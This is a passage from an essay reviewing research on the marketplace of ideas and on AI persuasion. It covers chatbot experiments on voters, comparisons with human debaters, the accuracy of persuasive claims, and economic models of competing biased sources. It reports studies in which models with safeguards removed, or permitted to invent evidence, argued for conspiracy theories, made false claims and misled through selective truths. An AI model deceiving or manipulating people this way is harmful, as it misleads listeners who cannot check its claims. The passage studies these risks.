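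Difficulty in checking can't explain every persistent error. In *Facts and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2009) argues that some false beliefs survive, and often spread, even though anyone can look up the truth. His examples include the beliefs that Barack Obama was born in Kenya and that astrology predicts the future. He sees little evidence for Milton's claim that truth wins in an open encounter. His examples are all errors that lasted, so they can't be used to estimate how many others died out once somebody answered them. But they do show that making the truth available isn't always enough. To explain these cases, we have to look at what believers want and whom they trust.

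### A child's medicine and a trade policy

A mother choosing a medicine for her child's fever decides what the child takes, and her family suffers if she chooses badly. She isn't hoping that a particular brand will turn out to be better. She can read the label and ask a pharmacist, and within a few hours she will have some idea whether the medicine is helping. Much of the checking happened before she reached the shop, because a regulator required the manufacturer to test the product.

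That evening she reads that a tariff will protect jobs. Her opinion will almost certainly not change the policy, though it may matter to her friends. She is also unlikely to find out whether she was right, because even if the tariff passes and employment rises, she can't see whether it would have risen anyway. She is as intelligent as she was before, but she has less reason to be careful about the tariff, less chance of discovering a mistake and more reason to prefer one answer.

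The cost of her mistake also falls mostly on other people. If the tariff costs each of 100 million households $1,000, it costs them $100 billion in total. With a one in ten million chance of deciding the outcome, her right answer is worth $10,000 to the country on average, but only a hundredth of a cent to her own household. This is the externality Caplan means when he says that strangers bear almost all the cost of a person's irrationality.

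These figures also suggest a reply to Downs. A voter who cares even slightly about strangers has a good reason to read up on trade, and many people do vote with the whole country in mind. But her concern for strangers gives her no feedback on whether her vote helped them. She may vote for the tariff out of sympathy for factory workers and never learn that it put some of them out of work.

Private decisions are not always safer from false claims than public ones. Schauer mentions customers who buy soap that supposedly washes away fat, and slippers and earrings that supposedly make the wearer thinner. They believe the advertisements even though they are spending their own money on their own bodies. Results are slow and vary for many reasons, and the customers badly want the products to work. Fevers usually pass without treatment, so a useless remedy can look effective. A vaccine is more like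 a tariff than a fever medicine, because a parent can't see the illness it prevented.

The mother at the pharmacy has a personal stake, but she also gets fairly quick results and has someone qualified to ask, and these probably help protect her too. Double Aspect makes the related point that democracy forces voters to live with at least a small part of the consequences of their choices. Under a dictatorship, most people's political beliefs affect nothing, so people are even freer to believe whatever they like, and the few who decide can push more of the harm from their decisions onto others.

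### Errors that lean one way

In *Shopping Badly*, the legal scholar Derek Bambauer (2006) argues that research on cognitive biases is a reason to abandon the marketplace of ideas as a guide to regulating communication. He opens with an example of a belief that persisted after it was refuted. American officials justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by alleging that the country had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors who searched afterwards concluded that Iraq had destroyed them in the 1990s. In an October 2004 poll, half of Americans still believed that Iraq had such weapons or a major programme to make them, and about 39% thought the inspectors' report had found one or the other, when it had concluded the opposite.

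The poll is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because defenders of the marketplace say that truth emerges over time, and the inspectors' final report appeared in the same month as the poll. But David Kay, who had led the search, had resigned in January after reaching the same conclusion, so the correction had been in the news for most of a year. The answers also depended heavily on politics, with 72% of President George W. Bush's supporters holding the false belief, compared with 26% of John Kerry's. We would expect a smaller gap if a universal flaw in human reasoning were responsible. The gap fits better with people believing what they want to believe, or trusting different people.

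People rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even when they have no political motive to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and *Belief*, a philosophical paper on how minds form beliefs, refers to forty-five years of research on it. *The Truth About the Truth* (2010), a review of 51 studies by Alice Dechêne and colleagues, found that people rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation truer than new ones, which is a moderate effect by the standards of psychology.

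But the effect fades. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr had 567 people rate the truth of trivia statements on a seven-point scale, after intervals from a few minutes to a month. Statements they had seen before averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14, and the gap shrank as the interval grew. A shift of that size might sway someone undecided, but it would hardly convert a firm opponent. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand reported in 2018 that seeing invented news headlines once before made them seem more accurate, but earlier exposure had no such effect on an absurd claim like "the Earth is a perfect square".

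Repetition makes true statements more believable too, so it helps whoever repeats a claim most often. Daniel Ho and Frederick Schauer's *Testing the Marketplace of Ideas* (2015) reports that listeners are also much more likely to believe a confident speaker, even though confidence is a poor guide to whether the speaker is right. People also tend to remember a plausible falsehood as having come from a credible source, so someone who read a rumour on an anonymous website may later recall seeing it in a newspaper.

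The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool, and he thinks critics draw the wrong conclusion from such findings. If speakers could mislead listeners at will, listeners would do better to stop listening, and human communication could not have evolved as it did. He thinks people therefore protect themselves by comparing a claim with what they already believe, considering the arguments for it, and asking whether the speaker is competent and has reason to lie.

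Mercier's historical evidence is mostly about mass persuasion that failed. He argues that Nazi propaganda worked best where antisemitism was already widespread, and that election campaigns and advertising change far fewer minds than people tend to think. He also doubts that people who repeat wild rumours believe them in the ordinary sense. In 2016 a conspiracy theory spread that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive. Mercier notes that one person who professed the theory left the restaurant a one-star review. Another arrived with a rifle to free the children, but hardly anyone else who professed it did anything of the kind.

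Mercier's account seriously challenges the idea that people will believe anything, but it does little to restore confidence in the marketplace of ideas. People who test new claims against their existing beliefs will reject many falsehoods, but they will also reject truths that conflict with their mistaken beliefs. Mercier thinks people more often dismiss good information than accept bad information. Vigilance should work best when people know something about the subject and a mistake would hurt them, as with the mother at the pharmacy. It should protect people less when they have no settled view on a distant question and no way to assess the speaker.

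### Attempts to test the marketplace

Ho and Schauer asked how to test the claim empirically, and concluded that existing research gives it "at best mixed support". They distinguish two questions: whether a statement's truth makes people more likely to accept it, and whether a society with open debate ends up with more accurate beliefs. A third question is whether large groups judge better than individuals. They do on problems with a correct answer, such as math problems. But groups often fail to use a relevant fact that only one member knows, and a strong leader can steer them toward a bad decision.

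In an older experiment that imitated how ideas pass between generations, the psychologists Mark MacNeil and Muzafer Sherif planted people in groups to give wrong answers about an optical illusion, then removed them and tracked later generations of participants. Plausible wrong answers influenced the groups for a while, but the groups eventually drifted back to what people would have said without the planted answers. The answers they returned to were also wrong, so the drift doesn't show a market correcting itself.

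Laboratory studies have trouble capturing a market that adjusts over years. Ho and Schauer discuss a law, struck down by the Supreme Court in 2012, that made it a crime to falsely claim to have won a military medal. If such lies become common, people grow suspicious, and somebody has reason to publish a database of genuine recipients. A ban might remove that incentive and leave the public more credulous. An experiment can measure how many people believe a false claim today, but not how many will believe it once others have had time to respond.

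For their own study, Ho and Schauer looked at the areas around polling stations where most American states ban campaigning, often within 100 feet. They used the addresses of over 1.3 million voters in the 2012 election to compare people who lived just inside these areas with people who lived just outside. In Hudson County, New Jersey, turnout was lower just inside, perhaps because those residents saw fewer posters and canvassers to remind them of the election. They found no comparable pattern in Manhattan.

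Ho and Schauer also examined a 2000 Massachusetts law that restricted approaching people outside abortion clinics. If anything, the abortion rate fell afterwards. They suggest that the law may have pushed opponents of abortion from loud protest toward quiet persuasion, which worked better. They call both findings tentative. In neither case did they measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, so the best-known attempt to test the marketplace of ideas did not test its central claim. Their work does suggest that restricting speech can have effects that neither side of the argument about truth would have predicted.

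### The same limits in government

Even if the consumption-side critique is entirely correct, it doesn't refute Holmes's comparative claim, because evidence about the public's errors doesn't show how often a censor would be wrong.

The critique may also count against regulation and elections. Regulators have the same biases as everyone else, and if voters can't judge claims about trade, they are hardly fit to choose the politicians who would appoint the regulators. Ingber makes a similar point about Mill, whose argument from human fallibility would count against any government action, not only censorship. Double Aspect adds that a state with the power to correct the market in ideas would judge ideas badly and use the power for its own ends.

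The objection works against a general power to police falsehood, but it is less convincing as an objection to all institutions that check claims. The contrast between the medicine and the tariff depends on incentives and feedback, and institutions can change both. An official at a drug agency has time, training and trial results, and may lose her job if she approves a dangerous product. She can be as biased as the mother and still judge the medicine better. But a minister deciding whether a report about his own government is false has a strong incentive to get it wrong. So the critique can support using a particular institution instead of open competition for a particular kind of question, if someone shows that the institution makes fewer mistakes.

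### What the critique predicts for cheap AI persuasion

The explanations of political error in this critique imply different effects of AI. If rational ignorance is the main problem, people are likely to use a chatbot that checks claims in seconds, and their beliefs should become much more accurate, because it removes the effort that kept them uninformed. If Caplan is right, easier checking should make little difference to beliefs that people enjoy holding, though it should help where a mistake would cost them money. Williams's account suggests that partisans will use the same chatbot to get better arguments for what they already wanted to believe. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving people a free and accurate assistant and recording what they ask it and whether they change their opinions when the answer is unwelcome.

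Truth advantage is how much more persuasive an argument for a true claim is than an equally skilled argument for a false one. If the critique is right, this advantage should be small when readers can't independently test the claim, and larger when they know the subject or will soon see the results. For example, it should be harder for a model to mislead people about the opening hours of their local polling station than about the long-run effects of a tariff. A large truth advantage on questions that readers can't check would be strong evidence against the critique.

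If audiences reward agreeable content, then people who can choose between chatbots should prefer one that shares their politics, and companies competing for users should offer such chatbots. This prediction would be wrong if users reliably chose, or paid more for, a chatbot that corrected them about politics. It could also be wrong if companies made chatbots more accurate for customers who use them at work, and this made their political answers more accurate too.

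The research on repetition implies that sending more messages can increase belief even if the arguments don't improve, but only modestly, and only if the messages reach the same people more than once. The gain should be largest for unfamiliar claims and fade over weeks unless someone keeps repeating them.

Mercier's view implies the most reassuring forecast. Cheap AI content should mostly reach people who already agree with it, and should rarely change opinions that people hold firmly or have to act on. If a machine that people knew was trying to persuade them caused large and lasting changes in such opinions, that would be strong evidence against his view. Short-lived changes limited to obscure topics would be consistent with it.

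## How AI changes minds and whether truth gives it an advantage

Hause Lin and colleagues came close to testing Mercier's forecast in an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a language model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had instructions to stay respectful, rely on facts and fit its arguments to that person's stated preferences. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

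The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. The first shift is about four times the effect of video ads in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. The effects were larger among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections, with opposition supporters moving by up to 10 points. According to David Rand, a senior author, in The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed their answer about how they would vote if the election were held that day.

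About a third of the effect remained a month later. Voters' opinions about presidential candidates are among their firmest, so these results are evidence against a strong version of Mercier's view. They don't overturn it, because the average Trump voter shifted only about four points and probably moved most of the way back.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on how AI persuades, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with a statement about one of 707 political issues, chat for about nine minutes on average with one of 19 language models that was arguing for one side, and rate the statement again. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

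OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when people chatted with it than when they read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the chat's effect remained.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. The researchers also tried their own form of post-training. They trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, enough to match the older GPT-4o, so an actor can get a persuasive model without using the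 best one.

Tailoring the argument to the individual helped surprisingly little: giving the model information about a participant's views and background added less than half a point on average. Smaller studies have had mixed results. In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the AI was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal data about its opponent, but there was no clear difference without the data. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study is the best evidence on tailoring because its sample was very large, but a chatbot that has talked with someone for years might tailor its arguments better than one that has only read a questionnaire.

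The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. The simple instruction produced a shift of 8.3 points. Moral appeals did worse, while an instruction to supply facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

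The same instruction to supply facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions shifted most when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call a state representative. That may be because chatbots suggest action mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

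Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with real campaign ads. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents was 20 points higher after a chat, and 13.5 points higher after a campaign video, than in a group that saw no political content. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an ad tested in an earlier study. The comparison favors AI, because the ads lasted a minute at most and a typical chat contained more than 600 words from the chatbot. The results show what a campaign could gain if people gave a chatbot that much time. These participants had agreed to do so because they were taking a paid survey.

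### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

A video is easier to outperform than a person who can answer back, and early comparisons of AI with human persuaders found little difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that directly compared the two and estimated AI's advantage at 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero.

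*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reports a different result from a series of experiments with newer models and much stronger human persuaders. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each person discussed one of ten British policy questions with an AI or a human, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they thought they could argue best, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

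The table shows how many percentage points each group of humans shifted people's opinions, relative to the opinions of people who chatted with an AI about something non-political. The last column shows how much further the AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
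| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

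The researchers then limited the AI's speed and message length to roughly match the debaters'. Debaters' messages had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI's had averaged 294 words and begun in under a second. When the AI had to write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners also reported weaker arguments and less learning, with smaller drops in how much they enjoyed the chat or felt understood. Word for word, the AI seems to have argued about as well as a well-prepared champion debater, and it won by saying five times as much.

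That may also explain why earlier studies found no difference. Someone writing a persuasive message in advance can take their time, so an AI's speed gives it no advantage, whereas in a live chat speed matters at every turn. The experiment probably exaggerated the gap somewhat, because its rules prevented copying and pasting, while a real campaign worker could keep a file of prepared answers. The results also apply only to typed conversations between strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do much better than a debater.

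Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. This is a correlation among 13 averages, and some other feature of fact-heavy conversations could be partly responsible. But the correlation fits the British results of the year before, and once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect any difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

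In a fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was also better than human canvassers at getting people to donate from a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, they increased donations by about 7 pence and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI's nor the humans' effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. The experiments tested single conversations, so they don't show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day.

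### The accuracy of persuasive facts

Most of these experiments were about policies or candidates, so they can't directly measure whether truth has an advantage, but the researchers could check the factual claims the models made.

In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to rate 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. But the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

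Selecting the most persuasive reply at each turn also lowered accuracy, though by less. In the freely available models, it raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. This is the market for adherents on a small scale, since selecting for persuasion produced more falsehoods even though nobody had asked for them.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. Rand, who also worked on these experiments, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model pushed to produce more facts apparently runs short of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones. So a persuader doesn't need to lie, but it also has little reason to remove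 its errors, since that takes work and doesn't persuade more people.

The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by an estimated 16 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Someone who talked to the most persuasive AI would hear roughly three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones. Whether that person ends up better informed depends on which claims they remember and whether the false ones matter more than the true ones.

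In the election dialogues, most claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This happened across countries and models, even though the researchers had told every model to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. In the US experiment, the pro-Harris model was more accurate and also moved opposing voters further, but we can't attribute that to accuracy because the two models were arguing for different candidates to different voters, and Trump supporters may have had more to learn about Harris.

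### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Researchers can use conspiracy theories to compare how well AI persuades people toward truth and toward falsehood. In an early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory and their reasons for accepting it. A model then argued against those reasons. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

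*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Talking to a fact-checking AI reduced their confidence in the claim more than simply telling them it was wrong. The strongest deniers changed the most, though they also had the most room to change. This may partly explain Schauer's puzzle of why false beliefs survive even though anyone can look up the truth, since a bare correction doesn't address the believer's particular reasons. Williams could reply that these Republicans probably kept supporting their party, and a drop in confidence about one claim doesn't show whether they did. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to theories about events that are still developing.

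In all of these experiments the AI argued for the truth, so it could have succeeded because its case was true or only because it argued skillfully. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. In it, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

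The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Its arguments against a conspiracy theory lowered participants' belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and its arguments for one raised belief by 13.6 points. The difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance, so on average truth had no advantage. The ordinary version of GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories just as readily and almost as effectively. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked them, and thought its arguments were stronger.

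Debunking was more likely to cause a large change in belief, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the conspiracy. After the experiment, the AI told the second group that it had misled them and rebutted its own false claims, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. So counter-speech worked here, but someone who meets a conspiracy theory online may never hear a correction. These people heard one within minutes, from the same kind of source that had misled them, and had no choice about hearing it.

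Telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments gave truth a clear advantage. Debunking still lowered belief by about 11 points, but promoting the conspiracy now raised it by only 4.6. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of conversations, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the conspiracy, it was only about two-thirds as effective as before. Either side can build a strong case with invented evidence, but the false side has less evidence to use when both are restricted to what is real.

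A model can mislead people using only true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Psychologists call this paltering. Accurate claims about secret government programmes in the 1960s, for example, can make an unrelated plot seem more likely. Fact-checkers would have nothing to correct in such a conversation.

The final experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence and no instruction to be truthful. Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracies by between 16 and 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, evidently because of how OpenAI had built it, and lowered belief by 14 points. Of the three models that complied, Claude was the most persuasive but had the lowest share of false claims (about 41%, compared with more than 80% for the other two), which again suggests that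 lying more doesn't make a model more persuasive.

Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the proportion who would share a post supporting the conspiracy by 24 percentage points. Arguing for the conspiracy raised that proportion by at most 9 points, and the increase could have been chance, even with the three models that did raise belief. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. The experiment measured only intentions, because the researchers thought it unethical to have people publish the posts. If real posting follows the same pattern, new believers in a falsehood will recruit fewer others than we might fear.

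### Truth helps people who are already confident

The people in the conspiracy experiments were already unsure, which may be why truth gave the AI so little advantage in persuading them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly examined how confidence affects that advantage. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, instructed to argue for one of the answers whether or not it was right.

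When the AI disagreed with people who were 50% confident, it was about equally good at talking them into the right answer and the wrong one, with an estimated advantage of one percentage point for the truth. Among people who were 90% confident, that advantage was about 17 points. Nearly all of the increase came from people who were right to begin with. The AI's success at talking them into an error fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. People who were wrong were almost as easy to correct when they were confident as when they were unsure, which fits the success of debunking among committed believers.

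The critique of the marketplace predicted a larger truth advantage among people who know the subject. But confidence is only a rough sign of knowledge, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves more expert in a field were no harder to persuade about it. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which suggests that willingness to work through an argument protects people more than believing they know the subject.

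A 17-point advantage also offers less protection than it might seem to. If an AI argued against each of 100 confident people, 55 of them right and 45 wrong, then at the estimated rates it would persuade roughly 33 to abandon the right answer and roughly 35 to adopt it. About 68 people would change their minds, but the number with the right answer would rise only from 55 to about 57.

True answers had an advantage only in conversation. When the adviser announced an answer without giving reasons, people were no more likely to accept a true one than a false one. Arguing seems to expose some of the weaknesses in a false position. The advantage was larger for human advisers, who persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, than for AI, which persuaded 78% and 63%. This difference could be chance, but if it is real, a more skilful persuader depends less on being right.

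Jones and colleagues note that their AI could generally give the right answer, so it may have argued better for positions it would have given anyway. It occasionally conceded when defending a false answer. A mistaken model might defend its error more convincingly than one told to lie, which would shrink truth's advantage further. Most of the participants were American undergraduates with no money at stake, and they might have thought harder about something that affected them.

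People learned to distrust a bad adviser only when someone told them the right answer after each conversation. With that feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of people on the fifth question, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. Voters rarely get such prompt and definite feedback on a claim about tariffs, so an adviser's bad record on political questions may do little to make it less persuasive.

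### Facts that the listener can't check

It isn't obvious whether changing one's mind after hearing 30 unverified facts is reasoning, but the facts are at least relevant. Suppose a voter comes to support cheaper rail fares after a chatbot tells her how many car journeys they prevented in another country. She is responding to a claim that would be a good reason if it were true, which is better than being frightened or flattered into agreement. She can't check the claim during the chat, but people accept unchecked facts from textbooks and doctors all the time, and it would be odd to say they learn nothing from them.

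We trust textbooks and doctors because they are usually right, and would trust them less if they weren't. But the people in the 2026 debates with experts barely reacted to accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. By Blocher's standard, a true belief acquired this way is little better justified than one based on a palm reader's correct forecast.

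How harsh that judgement should be depends on why more claims persuade more people, which the experiments don't settle. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the point that answers a listener's particular doubt. In both cases the listener is considering the content of the claims, even if she can't confirm them. But she may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. That used to be a reasonable shortcut. If human advocates can usually find 12 plausible points for a true claim and four for a false one, hearing 12 is good evidence that the claim is true. When an AI can produce 37 points for either side, the number of points is no longer evidence of which side is right.

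A voter doesn't have to check everything an AI tells her. If 30% of its claims are false, looking up two at random will expose at least one falsehood about half the time, and that might be enough to make her doubt the rest. But a rationally ignorant voter won't spend even five minutes checking. And if the AI is paltering, which means misleading her with true statements, each claim she looks up will be true and she will trust the AI more.

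The political scientist Lisa Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the ideal of letting the better argument win works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Accuracy alone doesn't meet that condition. An honest prosecutor could still badly mislead a juror who heard only the prosecution's evidence. In nearly all of these experiments, the listener heard from only one side.

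## What listeners learn when rival persuaders compete

Most experiments on AI persuasion test a persuader without a rival, so they don't show what happens when two compete. When Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot's arguments against a higher minimum wage, for example, nobody argued for the increase. If one chatbot would move people 12 points toward a policy and another would move them 12 points away, people who hear both might end up where they started, or they might side with whichever has the better evidence. Defenders of counter-speech are counting on the second outcome. The question matters because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, rival campaigns often target the same audiences.

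### When two biased sources are enough

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when people can make good decisions using only information from sources that want something from them. Suppose a town is voting on a plan to rebuild its harbour. The plan is worth between 0 and 10 to the town, and voters should accept it if it is worth 5 or more. The builder wants them to accept it whatever it is worth, and a rival port wants them to reject it. Both know the true value and can prove it.

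If the plan is worth 3, the builder keeps quiet and the rival port proves its value. If it is worth 8, the builder proves it. Voters decide correctly in both cases, even if they know nothing about harbours and never wonder about anyone's motives. Neither source cares about informing them, but the truth always helps one of the two. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) gives the general condition that, whatever the truth is, at least one source must want people to know it, and people must have access to every source.

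If voters heard only from the builder, they would have to be cleverer. When the plan is worth 3, the builder says nothing, and voters who assume that an unknown plan has the average value of 5 will accept it. Suspicious voters would reason that a builder with a good plan would have proved it. Goldman and Cox thought this "unraveling" argument rarely applied to public debate. Competition may therefore be unnecessary for sophisticated, well-informed listeners. It is most useful to people who don't ask why somebody is silent, which is encouraging for the marketplace of ideas because most voters are busy.

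### Taking the conditions away

Now suppose neither side can prove anything. Whatever the truth is, the builder says the plan is worth 8 and the rival port says it is worth 3. Voters hear the same two claims about a good plan as about a bad one, so they learn nothing from listening to both sides, even if each side repeats its claim a hundred times. A voter who hears two confident forecasts of what a tariff will do to wages is in much the same position.

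If claims are provable but the builder offers the rival port a share of the profits, both sides want the plan to pass. When the plan is worth 3, neither side will say so, and trusting voters accept it. Political parties that disagree about almost everything can still both want to keep quiet about something, such as the cost of a pension promise they have both made.

Paying news outlets to suppress a story gets more expensive as the number of outlets grows. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a simple model in which a government must pay each newspaper at least what it would earn by printing the story alone. If an exclusive is worth $3 million to a paper and suppression is worth $10 million to the government, the government would pay to silence three papers but not four. In 1971, after a court stopped the New York Times from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, the Washington Post began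 printing it. But extra outlets add little if they all rely on the same source, and the same is true of chatbots that learned from the same documents.

Voters also need to hear both sides. If half the town listens only to the builder, that half will accept a plan worth 3 even though the rival port has published the proof. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare this to a trial in which half the jury hears only the defence and the other half only the prosecution. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models readers who like to see their beliefs confirmed and newspapers that slant stories to suit them. When readers share the same beliefs, competition lowers newspaper prices but doesn't make the papers more accurate. If their beliefs differ, newspapers target different groups of readers and slant toward the extremes. Someone who read every paper could still get an unbiased picture, but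 readers who enjoy confirmation have little reason to do that.

The harbour example also assumes that presenting evidence costs nothing. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that when evidence is expensive to present, adding an opponent can leave listeners worse informed. In the paper's model, a source can't lie but can stay silent, and listeners can't be sure whether a silent source knows anything. Suppose the builder has moderately good evidence. Without an opponent, the builder pays to present it, because silence would make voters think worse of the plan than it deserves. With a well-informed opponent, the builder expects voters to move closer to the truth anyway, so presenting the evidence is less worthwhile and the builder may not pay for it. The opponent reasons the same way, and voters may lose more from this extra silence than they gain from having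 a second source.

The effect reverses when persuaders are penalized for hiding evidence. An additional source then always helps the listener, partly because it pushes the others to disclose more. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. Politicians rarely face a similar penalty for leaving out an inconvenient study.

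With two sources, a partial fall in the cost of presenting evidence can also make listeners worse off. If the cost falls to zero, each source reveals what it would have revealed alone, so a second source can only add information. AI may bring the cost of writing up evidence close to zero, though not the cost of gathering it.

### Rational listeners and hopeful ones

Persuaders often choose which facts to look for as well as which to reveal. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) models persuaders who start out knowing no more than anyone else and decide what to investigate. Suppose 30 of every 100 harbour plans are good, and voters accept any plan with at least an even chance of being good. A builder can commission a study designed so that all 30 good plans and 30 of the 70 bad ones pass. A plan that passes then has an even chance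 of being good, so voters accept 60 plans, half of them bad.

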